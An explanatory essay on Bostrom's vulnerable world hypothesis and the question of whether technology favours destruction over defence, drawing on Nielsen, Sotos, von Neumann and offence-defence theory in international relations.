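# Whether advanced technology favours destruction over creation, and what unsolved coordination means for long-run survival

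## What does it mean to say that technology may come to favour destruction?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that at least one future invention is so destructive, or so tempting to misuse, that a civilisation organised like today's would almost certainly come to ruin after making it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the hypothesis and gave it its standard definition in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in the journal *Global Policy*. It belongs to the study of existential risk, a field between philosophy and policy research that deals with dangers to humanity's survival or to its whole future. If the hypothesis is true, it bears on how openly scientists should publish and how much power states and international bodies should hold.

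A cruder version of the hypothesis is that technology makes it increasingly easy to destroy things compared with building or protecting them. This version combines several claims, some of which could be false even if the hypothesis itself is true.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom introduces the subject with a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report in which fellow physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce, but nobody could have known that in 1933. Bostrom then imagines that the physics had turned out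 differently, and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by arranging some glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way.

In this world, as in the real one, Szilard first thinks of secrecy. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. If he explains nothing, few will listen. So he goes to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein's support, and Bostrom supposes that the US government then bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, which is more than the two men could have hoped for. University departments close. The dismissed researchers and students speculate about the danger, and some guess right. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret on principle. Spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists also discover it for themselves. Bostrom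 adds that when many people can each release a piece of information on their own, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as their number grows, however unwise the release may be.

Controlling the ingredients would also fail. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate batteries, but broken glass would remain in the landscape for a long time, people would hide batteries, and civilisation needs metal. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people with grudges and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In his optimistic scenario, the survivors would live away from the cities without electricity or glass, under informers, police raids and on-the-spot execution for anyone who kept forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, order would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could assemble another bomb. Even then,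 the knowledge would survive or somebody would rediscover it, and the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

In the real world, the difficulty of making fissile material kept the bomb in few hands. Cold War arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, yet when Bostrom wrote, only nine states had any, and no non-state group was believed to have ever possessed one. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that little of this protection came from the energy a bomb requires. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. A large modern American warhead costs even less, about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including development. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in the same dollars. That money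 went on materials and know-how, and the energy figures don't rule out a cheaper route. In Bostrom's view, it was luck that no such route turned up.

### The urn and the exact hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a very large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far. The closest examples are the European inventions that allowed ocean crossings and conquest, which brought ruin to the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies, any of which could in principle be a black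 ball.

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The hypothesis doesn't specify a date or a particular technology. Its meaning depends mostly on how "default condition" and "devastation" are defined.

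The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the present world order, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns the act.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between countries, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
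3. Diverse motives. Individuals and states show a wide and recognisably human range of aims. Many of them act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term is wider because it also covers disorder within states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder. That failure is tolerable while one murderer can kill only a few people, but it would stop being tolerable if the same person could kill a million. Nielsen's reservation about the definition is that "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans. This matters little for policy on Earth, but it matters more to anyone who wants to turn the hypothesis into a general law about intelligent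 species, since Bostrom's conditions assume human psychology.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world output that lasts for more than a decade. No disaster of the twentieth century reached this scale. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, most of which returned within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know what losses would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. People who distrust state surveillance or world government might accept a good deal of either to avoid a nuclear holocaust, even one that most of humanity survived.

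An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This is usually much worse than devastation, and an event can be either one without being the other. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would count as devastation, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. A permanent halt to all invention might kill nobody on the day it began, but Bostrom would still class it as an existential catastrophe because it would prevent nearly everything humanity could have become. Exactly which events qualify depends on the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys several, which differ, for instance, on whether to judge an event by how things actually turn out or by the prospects at the time, and on whether the loss is of potential or of expected value.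 Bostrom also defines an existential version of his hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. This is a stronger claim than his main hypothesis, and evidence for the main hypothesis is not automatically evidence for it.

Other writers tend to change these points when they restate the hypothesis. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković writes that technological development makes devastation "likely", whereas Bostrom writes "extremely likely". Nielsen's loose summary is about intelligent species that wipe themselves out, which is closer to the existential version. A reader who finds the hypothesis obviously true or obviously false may be thinking of one of these variants.

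### Four types of vulnerability

A world can be vulnerable because too many people are able to destroy it (Bostrom's type 1), because a few powerful actors have reason to destroy it (type 2a), because ordinary behaviour adds up to disaster (type 2b), or through bad luck (type 0).

Easy nukes is the model for type 1, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. For almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and would not be deterred by any punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. One person with a home-made hydrogen bomb could not bring down civilisation, but several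 hundred, each acting alone, could destroy several hundred cities.

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they make a single bulky device of a few kilotonnes. A rich terrorist organisation would then be far more dangerous than it is now, but most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that the world as a whole would count as vulnerable. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same work produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release, and civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Bostrom's threshold on deaths alone is 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. A weapon that kills a million per use would have to succeed about 1,200 times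 to pass it, while one that kills two billion would have to succeed once. Some groups have shown a willingness to cause mass destruction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them.

In a type 2a vulnerability, a few strong actors, usually states, hold the destructive power and have an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, in large part because of missile submarines, and strategists widely credit this with keeping the Cold War stable. That stability might have been impossible if submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear explosion could have disabled other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody could have reliably detected a launch. Whichever side struck first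 would then have survived more or less intact and destroyed the other, so mutual fear alone could have started a war that neither side wanted.

In type 2b, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the same emissions lead to warming of 15 or 20°C instead of the roughly 3°C actually forecast. The actors need not be malicious, and the incentive could be small. He guesses that if a private act saved each person less than 1 per cent of annual income, half the world's population might well do it, even if civilisation could not survive that.

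Type 0 covers accidents that nobody saw coming. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. Before the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatonnes, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15. They had wrongly assumed that one component of the fuel would contribute nothing. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the earlier calculation had missed it, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

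Bostrom nevertheless does not treat this as a clean case of type 0. The leaders of the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, and might have gone ahead even with a known 1 per cent risk of igniting the atmosphere. That would have been a failure of rivals to restrain each other, which makes it a type 2a case in which the harm is a risk of catastrophe. He suggests that a race to build machine superintelligence could have the same structure. He counts a case as type 0 only if the people in charge would have proceeded even if perfectly coordinated, because they sincerely believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle-physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter, and eventually the whole planet, into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible,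 but their analysis could contain a mistake, as the one for Castle Bravo did.

### How a vulnerability opens and closes

In the easy nukes scenario, the vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the simple method. It ends if technology reaches a level at which people can affordably keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilisation regresses so far that it can no longer produce the explosions. Losing the ability to make bombs may not end the vulnerability, since finished bombs can outlast the factories that made them. The vulnerability is permanent if no adequate protection is physically possible and the knowledge and capability remain. Bostrom allows that this may be the case for nuclear weapons.

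It matters whether destruction would keep its advantage at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, the state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest level anyone could feasibly reach. At that point, inventors would have little left to discover about attack or defence. If protection tends to catch up eventually, the dangerous period is temporary, though perhaps long, and the problem is to survive it. If destruction keeps the advantage even at maturity, waiting for better defences will never be enough. Bostrom raises the second possibility without taking a position on it.

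Even a permanent vulnerability need not end in catastrophe. The hypothesis is that devastation becomes extremely likely while a civilisation remains in the default condition, and a civilisation can leave that condition. Bostrom calls a vulnerability stabilised when the world's institutions or capacities have changed enough to keep it from leading to disaster. In principle, people could achieve this by stopping technological development, altering the range of human motives, policing individuals far more effectively or governing the world as a whole. He expects little from the first two and considers much stronger surveillance and global governance the only general remedy, though one with its own dangers.

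### Three separate claims

The worry is much older than the hypothesis. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that industrial societies had so far absorbed the shocks of technology by spreading over more territory, and that they were now running out of room. He warned that a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. He saw no remedy in banning dangerous inventions, partly because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and partly because an authority able to enforce such a ban worldwide could exist only if the international problem had already been solved. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he put his hope in patience and day-to-day judgement. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder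 of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was concerned with individuals rather than states. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require no rare materials or large facilities, so that knowledge alone would enable mass destruction, and that their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He also held that destructive uses of nanotechnology are "far easier" to create than constructive ones. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, the cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) imagined millions of people each able to trigger a doomsday machine, so that one person's error would be enough. He doubted that the world would reach that point, because repeated outrages on a smaller scale might corrode society first. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he gave his well-known 50 per cent odds that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war in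 the coming century, but he thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

These essays contain at least three versions of the idea that technology favours destruction. They are easy to mistake for a single idea, but each can be true without the others.

Joy's remark about nanotechnology is a claim that destroying something takes less skill, energy or time than building it. It does not settle who would win a conflict, because it does not account for an opponent. Erasing a computer file is far easier than writing its contents, but copying the file is easier still, so an attacker who wants the contents gone for good may have much more to do than an owner who wants to keep them. The claim also compares destroying only with building, whereas a type 1 vulnerability depends on whether a great many people become able to cause mass destruction. The world could therefore be vulnerable even if building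 became easier faster than destroying did.

Von Neumann's remark that a minor nuclear invention could decide a war concerns what researchers call the offence-defence balance: the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend against that attack, for given parties and aims. The balance can favour the attacker even when the means of attack are very hard to make. Nuclear missiles are among the more difficult things states have built, but a shield against thousands of them may be harder still. In von Neumann's example the scarce resource is time, because the defender would lose the war that day even if they were certain to find a countermeasure the next year.

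Whether anyone has a reason to destroy is a separate question. Bostrom observes that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two nuclear powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. The weapons, their costs and the advantage of striking first would be the same. But motive can also depend on these other factors. In the original scenario, each side has a reason to attack largely because a successful first strike would remove the other's ability to retaliate.

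Bostrom's four types depend on these claims to very different degrees. Type 1 requires easy destruction, inadequate protection, and only a very small number of people with the motive. Type 2a can arise even when destruction has become no easier, because the incentive to destroy has grown. In the case of extreme global warming, nobody attacks anybody, and the whole problem is that people have an incentive to drive to work and heat their homes. The strangelet case involves no hostile motive either. Proving that destroying is physically easier than building would therefore not establish the vulnerable world hypothesis, and disproving that claim would leave several routes to devastation open.

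### An open question

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test because it is a claim that at least one black ball exists among all possible inventions, and no run of harmless inventions can refute that.

Nielsen gives a reason to take the possibility seriously nonetheless. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and cited his expertise in explosives. His mistake was understandable, because nobody who didn't know nuclear physics would expect bringing two inert lumps of metal together to destroy a city. Nielsen then imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary flames, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert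 coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite the sand, and the burning metal would be hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, freeing more oxygen and spreading the fire across the planet. The danger would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, after which any of them could start the fire.

Nielsen uses the imaginary planet to show that a civilisation could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without any sign of it, and that whether a world is vulnerable depends on accidents of the local environment as well as on the laws of physics. The example is not evidence that Earth has an equivalent vulnerability.

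The long survival of life is good evidence against disasters that nature could cause by chance, but much weaker evidence against those that take design. Nielsen accepts, up to a point, the argument that if some simple process could wreck the Earth, it would have happened by chance already and nobody would be here to discuss it. But billions of years of chance events have produced only a vanishing fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. An inventor who understands the principles can go straight to the unusual arrangement that does the damage.

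Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He chose it as a view worth holding in its own right, not as the strict negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. As defined, both hypotheses could be true. If a future weapon were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but leave the rest able to recover, it would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation without ending civilisation.

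## Why might destroying be easier than building and protecting?

The most general reason to expect destruction to be easy is that very few of the possible arrangements of a complex object's parts work. This is true of a mechanical watch, a power station or a living cell. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each part can sit in ten positions, and only one position of each will do. Then only one arrangement in ten billion works, and each extra part makes a random arrangement ten times less likely to work. A builder has to find the working arrangement, but moving almost any part is enough to stop the machine.

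This argument is hard to dispute as a comparison between destroying and building. It is a much weaker guide to whether destroying is easier than protecting, because it doesn't account for how hard the broken states are to reach or whether the system recovers from them. Nearly every point in a bowl is away from the bottom, but a marble nudged up the side rolls back down. Living things have many mechanisms with this effect, such as blood clotting and forest regrowth.

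A mosquito is far more complicated than a watch, and anyone can kill one with a slap. Yet people have attacked mosquitoes with drainage, insecticide and nets for more than a century, and most of the world still has them, because the survivors of each campaign breed. People have deliberately eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, after decades of international work. But hunters wiped out the North American passenger pigeon, mostly in the second half of the nineteenth century, though it had numbered in the billions. It bred slowly and gathered in huge colonies that were easy to find.

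Complexity is a poor predictor of how hard a species is to eradicate. Fast breeding and wide dispersal matter more. Humans live on every continent and can plan ahead, but they breed slowly and more than half of them live in towns and cities. Humanity could also survive very large losses. An event that killed 15 per cent of people would count as devastation under Bostrom's definition but still leave nearly seven billion alive.

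The counting argument applies to weapons too, since most of them are complicated. Influenza A has a genome of about 14,000 letters, which allows roughly 880 million different two-letter changes and 12 trillion three-letter changes. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses these figures to show how hard it would be to prepare a defence against every variant. But he notes that only a small fraction of the variants would differ from the original in how they function or how the immune system responds to them. Someone designing a worse virus would therefore have much the same problem as a watchmaker, because few of the possible arrangements would do what they wanted. The imbalance helps an attacker mainly where a crude tool, such as a match, is enough, or where the complicated part already exists in nature.

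### One gap or many layers

Attacking can be easier than defending because an attacker needs only one weak point, while a defender has to secure them all. If a defender has 100 weak points and secures each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who can find any point that fails will therefore get in about 63 per cent of the time.

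Sotos, a physician, extends this reasoning over time to answer the objection that no weapon could threaten civilisation for thousands of years without somebody inventing a defence. He supposes that biology allows a million different attacks, each needing its own countermeasure that takes a year to develop. If the attacks come one after another, civilisation is exposed for a million years, even though every countermeasure eventually works. He compares this to the stocks of undisclosed software flaws that attackers keep for breaking into computers. He also mentions a theorem about computer viruses that Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s. Another researcher had extended it to biology to argue that no medical treatment could stop every possible self-replicating invader. Sotos is not sure that the theorem strictly applies, so he relies instead on what he calls a truism, that defence generally lags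 behind offence.

The arithmetic favours the defender when an attacker has to get through several barriers in a row. Five independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts let through only one attempt in 32, or about 3 per cent. Defenders can often choose which of these calculations applies. Sotos's million years depend on each defence working against only one attack, but quarantine, clean air and protective masks work against pathogens that nobody has identified. Similarly, an organisation that keeps copies of its data on a disconnected machine can restore the data after a computer virus attack without identifying the virus.

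Redundancy has a similar effect. If a hospital has three generators and each fails a tenth of the time, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. They often aren't. One flood can ruin three generators in the same basement, and one software flaw can disable every computer that runs the same program. Sotos suggests that a civilisation of networked machines might be comparatively easy to attack for this reason, since designed software is probably less diverse than evolved organisms. He also warns that a weapon need not be very lethal if a dense population depends on a few critical systems with little slack. Spare capacity costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so there is usually pressure to cut it.

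Needing only one way in helps an attacker most where a single breach ruins everything, as with a submarine's hull or a secret that can't be taken back. Most targets are not like that. A terrorist who smuggled a nuclear bomb past every check would destroy one city but have to start again to destroy another. A single breach usually leads to general collapse only if the damage spreads by itself.

### Things that copy themselves

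A single copy of something that copies itself becomes more than eight billion copies after 33 doublings, which takes about 100 days if each doubling takes three days. The person who released the first copy does no further work, and the hosts supply the energy and materials. This is why Bill Joy feared self-copying technologies more than bombs, and why a small group could cause a global disaster with a pathogen.

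Pathogens are the main real example of destruction that spreads by multiplying, along with computer worms and, in a looser sense, fire. Bostrom adds a social example, the "runaway mob", which kills anyone it meets who refuses to join and so becomes larger and harder to resist. A nuclear explosion also depends on multiplication, because each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, but the process ends when the bomb blows itself apart, so it doesn't spread to other cities.

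Writers on nanotechnology have long discussed "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that consumes its surroundings to copy itself. People often dismiss the idea as science fiction. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, replies that something like it has happened on Earth at least twice, first with the origin of life and again when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. These cases are good evidence that self-copying things can remake a planet, but weaker evidence that they can do so quickly or completely. The rise of oxygen took millions of years, and microbes that cannot tolerate it still live in mud and in the human gut.

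Exponential growth also gives defenders an advantage that they lack against burglars. An outbreak shrinks whenever each case leads, on average, to less than one new case. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes at random and one case would infect R others if nobody were immune, this happens once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, defenders can stop the outbreak by making just over two-thirds of people immune, even though nearly a third remain unprotected. They can also combine partial measures. If one precaution halves the number of new infections and another, independent of it, cuts them by a third, together they bring an R of 3 down to 1.

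Defences can also multiply. An immune system beats an infection largely by copying the few cells that recognise it, and software companies can copy a repair as easily as criminals copy a worm. Things that spread can also run out of fuel, as a forest fire does at a river. A disease that kills its hosts quickly may have few chances to infect others, although this limit is much weaker if it spreads before symptoms appear. Self-copying does more than any other mechanism to let a small effort cause great damage, but it depends on a supply of susceptible hosts, which defenders can reduce.

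### Speed and deployment

A defence has to reach people before it can protect them. Sotos points out that unless people can be vaccinated widely in advance, defenders against a new pathogen must complete a long series of steps before the disease takes hold. They must notice the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, possibly manufacture billions of doses, and distribute and administer them. Somebody also has to decide in time to begin, which makes the decision-makers a possible target. Giving everyone their own supply of countermeasures and letting them judge when to use it would avoid that problem, but Sotos thinks this would require more trust in the population than any government has yet developed.

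There could be very little time to respond to a new threat. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory publishes a result in a leading journal and a blogger then explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction, which might leave hours or days to respond. A response can also come too late when damage builds slowly. In one version of his extreme global warming scenario, greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rise abruptly, so people would have plenty of time to act but no obvious reason to do so. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues more generally that defence against a new threat often requires a coordinated response from the whole of society, and that institutions change more slowly than technology does.

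Attackers, though, also have to deploy what they invent, so it is misleading to compare a fully deployed defence with an attack that has only been invented. When Sotos estimates how many people could end civilisation, he includes only those with the "full stack", his term for the ability to both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. He puts the present number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known. He adds that a biological weapon's ability to spread would make delivery easier but would not remove the problem.

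Aum Shinrikyo had the same difficulty. Police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend, quoted in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). Its attacks killed dozens. Bostrom expects that some dangerous inventions would require specialist equipment for several years before an average person could use them, and defenders could use those years to prepare.

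Defenders are at their greatest disadvantage when they can design a remedy only after the attack has begun, and do much better when a general defence is already in place, like the sprinklers in a hotel. Nielsen mentions a speculative biological equivalent proposed by the biotechnology executive Hannu Rajaniemi. Nobody has built the device it would require, which people would wear to detect a threat and adjust their immune systems against it in real time.

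### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls the worst combination of these properties a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. This is narrower than Bostrom's black ball, which could also be a weapon that only states can build. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today, but Nielsen thinks somebody will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions.

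Destroyers do not always have to supply the energy they release. His figure for the cost of a modern warhead comes from the American B83 bomb, which has a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes and cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. Per unit of energy, the bomb can cost less than electricity because its energy is already in the atomic nuclei, just as the energy of a forest fire is already in the wood, and the destroyer provides only the trigger. Builders rarely have this kind of help, since no natural store of energy turns bricks into a house. But $4.9 million was the price for a state with an existing weapons industry, and it is no guide to what a newcomer would pay.

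Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee in the 1970s that he knew such a simple way to make a bomb that he didn't want to describe it. At least two readers of McPhee's book then produced plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is still so hard to get. He thinks the episode suggests that just hearing something is possible can bring a capable person much closer to doing it.

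On the imaginary planet of magnesium sand, fuel covers the ground and the inhabitants lack only the knowledge of how to light it. Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry and did not calculate whether the fire would spread. If it would, then the known laws of physics allow a planet with a recipe for ruin.

A common argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches, is that anything so dangerous would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that a designer can search selectively, which is persuasive for complicated arrangements of matter. There are about 10^130 possible proteins just 100 units long, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so nature can have tried only a tiny fraction of these proteins. His reply is much weaker where nature keeps repeating the dangerous process. For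 example, cosmic rays have struck planets and stars at enormous energies for billions of years, which physicists cite as evidence that particle accelerators are safe.

The number of possible technologies also counts against Nielsen's own expectation. In *Which Future?* he argues that people will never invent more than a tiny fraction of them, however long they explore. A recipe for ruin might then exist in principle and never be discovered. He would presumably answer that research is not a random sample either. Scientists look for ways to control nature, and someone who learns how to make a drug less toxic has often learned how to make it more toxic. He calls this only a heuristic, and notes that it doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which came from the discovery of a new kind of process.

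### Why the same recipe can be harmless

Nielsen came to think that whether recipes for ruin exist depends on more than the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology, which he had first assumed would settle the question. Whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on how well people's immune systems already deal with it, which is an accident of history. European diseases were catastrophic for peoples in the Americas who had never been exposed to them, while many of the Europeans who carried the same pathogens had survived them in childhood.

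Existing immunity can also have gaps. Many of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms mostly use the same one. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms with every molecule reversed. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and that they could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Nielsen reports that several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up for this reason. The bacteria's spread would depend partly on food, because many ordinary nutrients would have the wrong form for them. The same bacteria might pose no unusual danger on a planet where both forms of life had evolved together.

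The order in which technologies are invented also matters. Intercontinental missiles would have been far less threatening if an effective shield against them had come first. Nielsen separates ordinary recipes for destruction from "dominant" ones, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment, whatever other technology existed. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant, though he considers it implausible. He takes more seriously a self-copying agent that is easy to create and hard to stop. Sotos suggests a biological attack that exploits the ability of every known organism to adjust its gene activity to its surroundings. If removing that ability were the only defence, no defence would be available. Neither writer shows that a dominant recipe exists. Without one, whether the world is vulnerable depends heavily on what people have built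 and prepared.

### What a friendly world would need

Preparation can limit destruction even when destroying is easy, as fire shows. Fire is easy to start, spreads by itself and can destroy in an hour what took years to build, so it has nearly every property that should favour the destroyer. Nielsen uses it as an example of how much easier attack is than defence. Yet fires no longer routinely destroy whole cities in rich countries. This is the result of fire-resistant building materials, detectors, inspections and fire services, rather than of making matches safe. According to a figure Nielsen cites, fire safety cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, close to 2 per cent of its economic output.

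He sees a possible parallel in biology. Laboratories built to contain dangerous airborne pathogens cost very roughly $1,000 per square foot, within a small multiple of San Francisco property prices. He infers that a society with a strong enough reason could afford to make its buildings much safer from disease. Nothing comparable would let an ordinary city withstand a nuclear explosion overhead, so protection against nuclear weapons depends much more on keeping people from obtaining or using them.

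Nielsen's friendly world hypothesis, a rival to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, requires that the end of civilisation remain avoidable even without drastic changes in policing or global governance. Fire safety is an encouraging example because ordinary governments, insurers and builders provide it. In his 2025 talk, which is mainly about artificial superintelligence, Nielsen says the best sceptical reply is that safety and dangerous capabilities develop together. He concedes that for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame, and he expects this to continue in the short term.

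His doubt is about sudden jumps in capability. Societies learn most readily from failures that are frequent, visible and survivable. After its Comet airliners broke up in mid-air in the 1950s, de Havilland strengthened their cabins, and deaths per airline passenger later fell roughly fiftyfold over 50 years. City fires similarly taught people about building materials. Survivors would also learn from a first accident that killed a billion people, but that accident would already meet the definition of devastation.

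Nielsen now thinks it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. By his account, the great powers in 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not endanger humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026 he judged that bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups, at far lower cost.

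## How is the balance between attack and defence measured, and how does it change with scale?

Scholars of international relations began measuring the advantage of attack over defence long before Bostrom named his hypothesis. They were interested in the security dilemma, which arises because a state that enlarges its army for protection also becomes better able to invade. Its neighbours feel less safe and arm themselves too, even if nobody wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma gets worse as attack becomes easier relative to defence, because states have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first.

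Beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. By 1914 machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger, but many European leaders expected quick, decisive offensives and had planned for them. The armies spent years wearing each other down.

Jervis included in the balance both how much a given sum achieves when spent on attack rather than defence and how much a side gains by moving first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, follow later writers in treating these separately. This is sensible because, with nuclear weapons, attack has long had the advantage on cost, but neither superpower could gain by striking first while the other's submarines would survive to retaliate.

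### A ratio of costs

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome forces worth $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favours the defender. The ratio is specific to the parties and their aims. An army that could seize a border province at 2:1 might need 10:1 to occupy the whole country, and mountainous terrain would change both ratios.

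An old military rule of thumb also gives a ratio of three to one, meaning attackers need about three times the defender's strength to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the rule to the place where the fighting happens, which makes it less reassuring for defenders. Even when two armies are the same size, the attacker can outnumber the defender three to one in a single valley by concentrating its forces there while the defender has to guard every valley.

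Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, compares measuring the balance with measuring inflation, a concept everyone understands but statisticians can only measure using an arbitrary basket of goods. He imagines an annual exercise at the US Army's training centre in California. One commander would get a fixed sum to buy any conventional weapons on the market and defend a position. A second commander would attack with larger and larger sums until the attack succeeded in, say, 70 per cent of trials. Analysts could compare the final sum from year to year, but they would learn little from it about past eras or what leaders at the time believed. They also could not run the exercise for weapons that have not been invented, which matter most for the vulnerable world hypothesis.

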